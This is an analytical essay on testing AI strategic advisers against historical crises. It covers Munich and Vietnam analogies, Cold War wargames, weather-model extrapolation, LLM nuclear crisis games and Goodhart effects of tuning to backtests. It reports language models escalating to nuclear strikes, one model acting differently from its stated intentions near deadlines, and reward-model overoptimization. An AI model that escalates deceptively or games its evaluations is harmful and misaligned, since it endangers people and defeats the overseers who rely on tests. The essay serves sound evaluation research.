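Leaders also reasoned from history. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within six months he had destroyed the rest of the country. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman thought of the aggressors of the 1930s, whom nobody had stopped in time, and sent troops. When President Johnson announced in July 1965 that he was sending more troops to Vietnam, he told reporters that Munich had taught Americans that success feeds an aggressor's appetite.

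The intervention in Korea saved the South, which seemed to confirm the lesson of Munich. But that lesson didn't cover when to stop. American-led forces pushed on towards the Chinese border, China entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953.

Gural, in *Is This Another Munich?*, argues that the lesson of Munich rests on bad history. Britain's army could barely fight on the continent until 1939, so Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was negotiating from weakness and knew that another year of preparation would help. Historians still dispute whether the extra year helped Britain more than Germany. The same precedent can also support opposing arguments. During the Cuban missile crisis, Gural notes, Kennedy's advisers cited Pearl Harbor both to warn of a Soviet surprise attack and to argue against launching an American one.

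### Did Cuba mislead the planners of Vietnam?

In 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam and gradually stepped up the attacks, hoping that Hanoi would give in before the heaviest ones. Critics of this "graduated pressure" often trace it to the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy started with a blockade, kept heavier options in reserve and got the Soviet missiles removed. Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy from 1964, later said that officials had seen gradual force succeed in Cuba and expected the same result in Vietnam. *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), by the soldier and historian H. R. McMaster, argues for this link at length.

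Vance's testimony is direct, but he gave it after the war had gone wrong, and other evidence suggests that Cuba was only one influence. The Pentagon was already rehearsing a war in Southeast Asia before the missile crisis, in the Sigma wargames. The first took place in 1962, a full two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the American side tried to bomb the North into submission in every game. Before the crisis, Schelling and others had also written about using limited force to bargain. And fear of bringing China into the war, as in Korea, was enough by itself to make Johnson escalate slowly.

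The Cuban missile crisis probably made officials more confident in a strategy they had other reasons to choose. Some of that confidence rested on a false account of the crisis. Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey but didn't tell Johnson, his vice-president, who could easily have believed that pressure alone had worked. McNamara, Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, knew about the promise, so ignorance of it doesn't explain their advice.

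In one of the third-wave studies, Alexander George, David Hall and William Simons compared American pressure on opponents in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. They argued that such pressure works only under special conditions, above all when the side applying it cares more about the outcome than its opponent does. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles from Cuba and still govern the Soviet Union, but North Vietnam's leaders would have had to give up unifying their country, for which they had been fighting for years. This was concept shift, because a method that had been right in 1962 was wrong in 1965. George, Hall and Simons published their explanation in 1971, six years after the bombing of North Vietnam began.

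### How leaders choose comparisons

The historian Ernest May argued in his 1973 book *"Lessons" of the Past* that policymakers often rely on history and usually use it badly. They seize on the first comparison that comes to mind and rarely ask how it might mislead them.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examined the Vietnam decisions of 1965. Gural cites his definition of an analogy as the inference that two events alike in one respect may be alike in others. Khong argued that leaders use analogies to think, as well as to win support for decisions they have already made. An analogy helps them decide what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do. It also shapes their view of whether a policy will work, whether it is right and what dangers it carries.

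Khong found that Korea influenced the 1965 decisions on Vietnam more than any other precedent. Policymakers inferred from it that a communist North was attacking its neighbour, that the stakes were high and that intervention could succeed, but also that too much force would bring in China. These lessons help to explain why Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heaviest bombing. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, preferred the precedent of the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but he persuaded few colleagues. In Khong's account, leaders tend to pick comparisons by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence.

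Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a remedy in *Thinking in Time*, a 1986 book for officials. Officials first list what is known, what is unclear and what people are presuming. They then write down how the present case resembles each precedent and how it differs. They also trace the problem back to its beginning and ask what new fact would change their minds.

In 1965 such a comparison with Korea would have shown large differences. North Korea had openly sent a regular army across a border, and the United Nations had backed the defence. In South Vietnam much of the enemy was a guerrilla force inside the country, and the government kept changing.

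Listing differences does not guarantee a good answer, however. In June 1965 Bundy wrote Johnson a memorandum comparing the American position in Vietnam with the French one in 1954. He found many differences, including that France had been a colonial power with a deeply divided public, and concluded that the comparison didn't hold. The differences were real, but the United States still ended up with a similar result. Neustadt and May drew their method from case histories whose endings they knew, so there is little evidence that officials who follow it make better decisions. Their method does at least leave a written record of the reasoning that others can check.

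### Rehearsing a war instead of remembering one

Ball also had evidence from war games. The Sigma games ran from 1962 to 1967, with Bundy and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay among the players, and each took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run. The scenarios, rules and players changed, but the games repeatedly predicted that bombing would fail and that the war would be long and costly. According to the Hoover Institution, they also predicted the scale of discontent at home years before it peaked. In 1964 Ball asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective.

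Schneider and Ganz found little evidence that the games changed any key decision, and no proof that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara objected that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

Proud Prophet, a later game described in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (Jones, 2026), has the opposite reputation. In 1983 it tested America's actual war plans against a team playing the Soviet Union. Several hundred people took part, and Schelling ran the team of umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins.

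The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When NATO's line began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and both sides escalated to larger ones. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger followed NATO doctrine to its last stage, an all-out nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the simulated war.

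Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed). They also stopped assuming that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, also credits the game with helping to turn American policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation, but offers no evidence for this.

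The evidence that Proud Prophet changed policy is weak. The Pentagon has declassified the official report, but Jones notes that the censored version omits the findings. The claim therefore rests mainly on the accounts of Bracken and of Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and both had reason to think it important. President Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. NATO kept until 1991 the doctrine that had led to disaster in the game. Proud Prophet may well have changed Weinberger's mind, but it is much harder to show that it affected what the United States would have done.

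The game's lessons about the Soviet Union are also uncertain, because Americans played the Soviet side. They used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so their refusal to accept a ceasefire was an informed guess about how Moscow would act. The game is better evidence about the players on the American side, though it was only one game. They knew the doctrine and did not want a nuclear war, but following the doctrine led them into one.

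### Eighty years without a test

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no one has been able to check the strategists' theories against a real nuclear war. The absence of such a war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk had been 3 percent a year, the world would have had about a 10 percent chance of getting through the next 77 years without a nuclear war. At 1 percent a year the chance would have been 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would have been 93 percent. The record is evidence against a very high risk, but it can't firmly separate a small risk from a tiny one. It also can't show how much deterrence contributed compared with luck or leaders who never wanted a war.

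Events have tested the strategists' answers to smaller questions. Brodie's idea of hiding a retaliatory force at sea became standard practice, and the United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960. Graduated pressure failed in Vietnam. A backtest set in 1946 or 1965 could fairly score an AI adviser on questions like these, but not on how to fight a nuclear war.

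Brodie's case is weaker evidence about who gives good advice in a new era. People still read his essay because so much of it held up, while most of what others wrote about the bomb in 1946 has been forgotten. His earlier work was on sea power, and a government that judged him on it would have learned little about his views on the bomb. It might have learned more by giving him an old naval doctrine, changing one fact about the ships, and checking whether he noticed which conclusions no longer followed.

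## How do AI models perform outside the conditions they were trained or tested on?

Researchers can test how an AI model handles an unfamiliar kind of event by removing that kind of event from its training data, retraining it, and checking how it performs when one occurs. They couldn't have done the same with Brodie, because nobody could have made him forget the last war. The cleanest of these AI experiments is about hurricanes.

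### Severe storms and mild ones

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather. Given the current state of the atmosphere, it predicts the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one, until it has a forecast for several days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, worked with a model called FourCastNet and weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained it on five versions of the data:

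- all of it
- all of it except periods with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 (a strong hurricane or typhoon), which made up about a quarter of the total
- all of it except a different quarter, picked at random from periods without strong cyclones
- two versions that left out strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific

They trained five models on each version and tested the resulting 25 models on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

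When strong cyclones were removed from its training data, the AI weather model FourCastNet forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones as well as it did when trained on all the data. But it could not predict how strong the strongest cyclones would become. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. The models trained on all the data predicted this about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover to about Category 3. When the researchers started a forecast from a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on, and nothing in any of their forecasts indicated an error.

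Having less data can't explain the failure, because models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. An AI strategic adviser with the same flaw could treat an extreme crisis as a moderate one that will soon calm down, yet still have a good average score because it did well on dozens of moderate crises.

Training on severe storms from elsewhere helped FourCastNet forecast strong western Pacific cyclones, but only if the storms had the same causes as the cyclones. Models trained on everything except the western Pacific's strong cyclones still predicted that all 13 test cyclones there would intensify, and for 3 of them did about as well as models trained on the full data. This is probably because tropical cyclones there work much like those elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although they stayed in the training data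 and had equally low air pressure at their centres. Differences between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat from condensing moisture drives tropical cyclones.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the successful models had learned the physics. In a real cyclone, wind speed and air pressure balance each other in a known way. None of the models they checked reproduced this balance near the centre of the storm, and the ones trained on all the data came no closer than the ones that failed. The successful models seem to have forecast strong cyclones well because their training data included strong cyclones, not because they had learned this balance. Sceptics have a similar worry about AI advisers, that they succeed only by matching new cases to old ones.

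The experiment covers one fairly early AI weather model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same way, but they did not test any. Some other kinds of extreme weather may be easier to learn from milder examples.

A study of climate models gives weak evidence of the same pattern. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three models only on conditions from 1850 to 2014, then tested them on later years and on scenarios for the rest of the century. Temperature predictions held up fairly well, but errors in predicted rainfall rose by up to 8.4 percent for the model that was initially the most accurate. Even on familiar conditions, all three models had errors several times larger than those of the best such models,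 so it is hard to say how a good model would have done.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A much larger comparison at first seemed to confirm the cyclone result. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model, which calculates the weather from equations of motion (described in Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*, 2026). They looked at heat, cold and wind beyond anything recorded at the same place between 1979 and 2017. The AI models usually did better than the physics-based model on ordinary weather, but they underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record.

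In October 2026 two groups reported nearly the opposite. Both compared AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of possible forecasts, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that 39 to 45 percent of record temperatures were higher than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the two AI systems. The gap was smaller when they checked the forecasts against thermometers at weather stations, at 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52 percent for the AI systems. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all four AI systems they tested beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records two days ahead, with error scores for heat 18 to 34 percent lower. Results for wind were mixed.

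Part of the explanation is that the earlier study used AI models that give a single number. Suppose tomorrow has a 30 percent chance of reaching 42°C and a 70 percent chance of reaching 37°C, and the local record is 40°C. Training usually pushes a single-number model towards the average, 38.5°C, so it forecasts no record even if it has the chances exactly right. The physics-based model calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes show 42°C. An ensemble can show both possibilities.

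Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days also affects the results. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single-number forecasts in several ways. When they scored only actual heat records, the physics-based model generally did best, as in the earlier study, but it also forecast many heat records that never happened.

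| Model | Actual records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models did better than the physics-based one at longer range on a score that counts false alarms more heavily than misses. Biegert and colleagues think this score probably favours AI models, just as the other score favours the physics-based model. Once they corrected each model for its tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, most of the difference disappeared.

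In the October results from Van Velthoven and colleagues, about 99 percent of one AI system's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell and the system had rightly given a record a lower chance. That is useful in a forecast, but it's different from predicting the records that did happen. Very few cases went far beyond the old record, with only 28 for heat at the most extreme level they examined. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate, and they leave open whether such models can forecast unprecedented cyclones.

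The studies also differ in what they count as unprecedented. A record temperature in London may be new for London but resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, so there is still overlap. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data, which left their models with nothing comparable to learn from. The objections to the earlier study don't apply to theirs either, because the models that failed and the models that succeeded had the same design, faced the same test, and differed only in their training data. So the cyclone result still stands, and the October papers show that AI models can handle events that are new in one place but familiar in another.

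Backtests on famous crises risk the same scoring error. If testers include only confrontations that nearly led to war, an adviser that always expects the worst will look perceptive, because the test contains none of the quiet disputes in which it would have raised a false alarm. An adviser that reports only the most likely outcome will rarely mention a disaster it considers 30 percent likely.

### How much does weather resemble strategy?

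Weather is easier to model than strategy in several ways. The laws of physics will be the same in the next storm, and a hurricane doesn't change course because someone has forecast it. FourCastNet also learned from 37 years of continuous global data, whereas the record of serious international crises contains perhaps a few dozen cases. If a model can't extrapolate from mild storms to severe ones even with these advantages, there is little reason to assume that an AI adviser could handle an unprecedented crisis by matching it to old ones.

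But FourCastNet learned only from numerical data about the atmosphere. A language model can read about an event that has never happened and the theory of why it might. A person who has never experienced a Category 5 hurricane can still know that warm water feeds hurricanes and expect a worse one over a warmer sea. The cyclone experiment is weak evidence about an adviser that can reason this way. Experiments that put language models in simulated crises and vary the conditions are more relevant.

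### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war against cities. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Once a model reached the level of nuclear threats, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an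 accident would make its action more extreme than it had chosen. The opponent would not know it was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. Twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
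| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

A government that tested the three models only on slow crises would have ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last, the reverse of their order in crises with a deadline.

However, winning these games is a poor measure of good advice, because models often won by threatening or using nuclear weapons. A leader would probably care more about how far each model escalated, and GPT-5.2's change in that respect is more worrying. It used nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances without a deadline (two of which were the two sides of a game against itself), but in all eight with one. Someone who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought it the most cautious of the three models. Claude and Gemini were each about as aggressive with a deadline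 as without one.

GPT-5.2's opponents were surprised in the same way. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it spent 18 turns mostly holding back or doing less than it had threatened. On turn 19, Gemini predicted from this pattern that it would launch a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned these into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weak resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy its cities. Gemini and Claude had both described GPT-5.2's past behaviour more or less accurately, but they had not seen how it acted when it was about to lose for good.

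### How firm are these results?

The samples are very small. If deadlines made no difference, swings in wins as large as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The two swings also overlap, because Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 faced different opponents in the two conditions. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in that condition, while five of its eight with a deadline were against Gemini. The change in GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons is firmer evidence, because a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, even if its game against itself is counted only once.

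It's less clear that the deadlines caused the change. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The games without deadlines were about the loyalty of allies and the rise of a new power. The games with deadlines included a crisis in which the players learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". A model that escalated in those games may have been responding to the story rather than the deadline. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story in earlier rounds, when nothing enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

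All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The finding that GPT-5.2 becomes aggressive near a deadline is therefore of limited use to a government choosing an adviser now. The more general finding, that a model's caution can depend on a condition a test leaves out, will probably stay relevant longer.

### Games in which nobody had to win

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games in Payne's tournament, and no model ever chose any of the eight actions that meant giving something up. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the positions from before the crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier study, in which Rivera and colleagues put five older models through simulations that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular provocation.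 All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

Dustin League and William Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same when they set up a game between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three versions of it:

1. The players set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
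2. One side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the game went nuclear.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' character. They ran each version only a few times and say that this can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. A menu with many rungs of nuclear action might itself encourage a model to use them. But League and Dawson's players seem to have described their moves freely in all three versions, so the lack of a menu doesn't explain why the third turned out differently from the second.

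### Cold War reading or the rules of the game?

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the published writing that language models learn from. The best-known writing on nuclear strategy, by authors such as Brodie, Schelling and Jervis, is largely about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after a few weapons have gone off, or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and mostly keep their doubts for private meetings that never reach the training data. A model could learn from this that a leader under pressure should escalate.

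If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, it is a serious problem for transfer. An adviser could do well on the Cuban missile crisis because its training data suits that crisis, then apply the same habits to a dispute over a data centre, where they may fit poorly. Panda and Reddie call the explanation plausible but have not tested it.

Some of the reasoning in Payne's games sounds like this literature. The models wrote about escalation ladders, credibility and windows of opportunity. In one game, Claude justified a series of nuclear strikes by arguing that every rival in the world would notice if it backed down. This is the belief about reputation that Jervis criticised. But the scenario given to the established power already included the premise that backing down would set off challenges around the world, so Claude may simply have accepted that premise.

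Payne's two states were also close copies of the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, including a young Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. He considers the objection that this pushed the models towards Cold War behaviour. His main answer is that the three models behaved very differently given the same description, and that a Cold War script should have led them to manage the crisis carefully, not reach nuclear war within a few turns. This shows that the description did not determine the result, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been. Testing that would require games without the Cold War details.

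League and Dawson report a clearer case of a model repeating what it read in training. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An adviser that did this in a real crisis would be ignoring the facts of that crisis. The example supports only part of what Panda and Reddie claim, however, because repeating a famous event does not show a general preference for coercion.

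The main difficulty for their explanation is that a model's training texts don't change between games. GPT-5.2 had learned from the same texts when it held back as when it launched nuclear strikes. League and Dawson's players avoided war twice before the objective changed. The training texts may have made escalation an option, but something in the game had to trigger it.

An objective can't be the whole explanation either. Payne used the same story about wavering allies for several pairs of models. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. When Claude played Gemini, the game reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. The stakes were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from how each pair interacted. Payne thinks a later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people rate as helpful and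 harmless, may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. The instruction to settle a border dispute on its own terms also didn't mention nuclear weapons, and Red could have offered money, gone to arbitration or waited. The text it was trained on might well explain why it did something else.

The evidence that objectives matter is better than the evidence about reading, because League and Dawson changed the objective and saw a different result, though only in a handful of games. League and Dawson propose a proper test that would use one model and one scenario, vary the objective and the menu separately, and need only a few hundred runs. That would not test Panda and Reddie's claim. Testing it would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the literature on deterrence and one without it, as Sun and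 colleagues did with cyclones. This would be far more expensive for a large language model than for FourCastNet.

A government's backtest normally gives the adviser the facts and asks what the leader should do. A president in a real crisis is more likely to ask something like how to get the missiles out by Friday, which sets both an objective and a deadline. In these games, adding an objective and a deadline accompanied a shift from caution to nuclear weapons, so an adviser's answers in a backtest may be a poor guide to its advice in a real crisis.

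## What goes wrong when advisers are tuned to historical tests?

A developer that wants a government contract is unlikely to run a backtest only once. It can use the test to build the adviser, for example like this:

1. Make 1,000 versions of an adviser, with different instructions, settings and training examples.
2. Score every version on the same thirty past crises and keep the best.
3. Train that version on the scores, so that it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well.
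4. Make 1,000 variations of the result and repeat.

Tuning doesn't require any cheating. Each round makes good advice more likely, because good advice scores well, but it also makes anything else that scores well more likely. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can then fail. In the regressional kind, a high score is partly luck. In the extremal kind, tuning pushes the adviser into conditions where the old link between score and quality no longer holds. In the causal kind, the developer raises the score in a way that doesn't improve quality. In the adversarial kind, somebody with other aims exploits the measure.

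### A high score is partly luck

If the thirty crises happen to include several in which a blockade worked, a version that slightly favours blockades will do well on those crises even if its judgement is poor. Among 1,000 versions, some will have habits that happen to suit the sample. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Its size is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose each version's score is its skill at past crises plus luck. Skill and luck are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other and across versions.

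- The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.
- The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
- Skill accounts for half of the variation in scores, so the winner's expected skill is half its score, or about 2.3. The general formula is in a paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.
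- If skill in new crises has the same spread and a correlation of 0.3 with skill in past ones, the winner's expected skill in new crises is 0.3 × 2.3, or about 0.7.

The same calculation for other numbers of versions gives:

| Versions tried | Winner's score | Its skill in past crises | Its skill in new crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
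| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Choosing the winner is still worthwhile, because an adviser with a skill of 0.7 in new crises is better than about three-quarters of the field. But treating its score of 4.6 as a measure of that skill overstates it more than six times. Going from 1,000 versions to a million adds 2.3 points to the winning score but only about 0.3 to skill in new crises.

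Testing the winner again on crises that weren't used to choose it would correct for luck. Its luck from the first test wouldn't carry over, so its expected score would fall to 2.3, which is its real skill at past crises. The retest wouldn't correct for the change of era, which would require holding out a whole era. Choosing the winner with four times as many crises would also help, because it would halve the standard deviation of luck and raise the winner's expected skill at past crises to 2.9, but there may not be enough past crises to do this.

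Held-out crises also become less reliable as a test the more often a developer uses them to compare versions of an adviser. If a developer tests 1,000 equally skilled versions on the same held-out crises, and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the luckiest will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average without being any better than the rest. So the number of times a developer has used a test matters almost as much as the score, and a government should ask for both.

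The problem is worse when the developer trains the model on the cases instead of only using them to choose between versions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions from the betting site Polymarket whose answers were already known. They found that repeating questions caused severe overfitting, meaning that the model fitted those particular cases instead of learning patterns that apply to others. They therefore used each question once, in date order. This was practical because they had 10,000 real questions and generated another 100,000, whereas a developer with thirty crises would run out almost immediately.

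Writing hundreds of forecasting questions about each crisis would help the developer measure calibration, but two hundred questions about October 1962 can't substitute for two hundred separate crises. An adviser that has misjudged Khrushchev will get many of those questions wrong together.

### If the luck isn't so well behaved

The assumptions behind the 4.6 are generous in some ways. A thousand versions of one AI model share most of their strengths and mistakes. Shared luck raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect which version wins, but it makes the winner look better than it is. Similar versions also differ less in skill, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

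Whether the errors are normally distributed matters more, because a normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of optimising a measure depends on how often such errors occur. If they are common enough, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful.

Suppose one in 500 versions of an adviser benefits from a grading quirk that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its skill. A developer that tries ten versions will probably have none with the quirk, and its highest-scoring version has an expected skill of about 1.1. A developer that tries 1,000 will probably have at least one, and a version with the quirk will then score highest. The expected skill of the winner drops to about 0.6, so the developer that tries a hundred times as many versions gets a worse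 adviser on average.

### Trading strategies that worked on paper

Investment firms have used backtests for decades because old prices are plentiful and easy to replay. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared backtested and live results for 215 strategies that investment banks had promoted. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, was 73 percent lower live than in the backtest. The drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, as one would expect if complexity gave designers more ways to fit past data.

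Wiecki and colleagues (2016) studied 888 trading algorithms by users of the platform Quantopian, each with at least six months of later results. Sharpe ratios in backtests explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

Besides overfitting, strategies disappoint because other investors learn of a profitable pattern and trade on it, which shrinks the profit. McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated the two effects for 97 published predictors of share returns. Returns were 26 percent lower after the original data ended and 58 percent lower after publication. Overfitting can account for at most the 26 percent, since publication didn't change the patterns themselves.

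Historical tests could predict performance better or worse for strategic advisers than for trading strategies. Competition removes large, obvious profits, so good trading strategies are only slightly better than bad ones, and luck easily hides the difference. AI advisers may differ from one another much more. But a trading strategy can draw on thousands of days of prices, while an adviser has far fewer past crises to draw on, and a large AI model has far more adjustable parts than a trading rule. If Wiecki and colleagues' result about repeated backtesting carries over, an adviser's fifth score on the same crises deserves less trust than its first.

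### Too much tuning

Extremal Goodhart can make a higher score a bad sign, whereas ordinary luck only makes a score misleading. Suppose that among untuned advisers, those that list more unknowns tend to give better advice because they have thought harder. A panel of judges notices this and gives credit for each unknown. Tuning then produces an adviser that lists forty unknowns and reaches no recommendation before the deadline. The panel's rule was a fair approximation for the advisers it had seen, which listed between two and eight unknowns.

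Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a second version, in which the relationship really changes at some boundary. Each extra day spent waiting for intelligence might improve the advice until the missiles become operational, and be disastrous after that. An adviser tuned towards patience on cases that ended before the boundary would keep recommending patience after it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between filling gaps in data and extrapolating beyond it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

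Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large AI model's ratings instead and treated those as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate the ratings, then used the smaller models to improve a chatbot's answers. In the simplest method, the chatbot wrote *n* answers to a question, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller model rated highest. They then checked how the large model rated that answer.

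At first, picking from more answers improved true quality. Beyond some point, quality fell, although the small model's ratings went on rising. The curve was close to

true quality = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the chatbot's usual ones. It grows slowly with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the small model and its training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, quality peaks at 0.83 when the small model picks from about 43 answers. It falls to 0.66 with 1,000 answers and to 0.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

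If luck was normally distributed, it could not have caused the fall by itself, because expected quality would keep rising with the rating. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart effects. The small model had learned to recognize good answers among ordinary ones, and heavy selection produced answers unlike any of those.

For an adviser, the equivalent would be an automatic grader. Expert review is slow, so a developer might have experts compare a limited number of recommendations, train a model to imitate their choices, and tune the adviser to score well with that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger graders and more comparisons delayed the harm from tuning too far. Penalizing differences from the original chatbot had about the same effect as stopping the tuning early.

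Fresh judgements would also help, according to a calculation in the same paper. If a developer splits the tuning into several rounds and trains a new grader on fresh judgements for each, the final quality should rise with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The calculation assumes that every round behaves alike, and the method doesn't reduce the part of the score that is due to luck.

### What newer work adds to the curve

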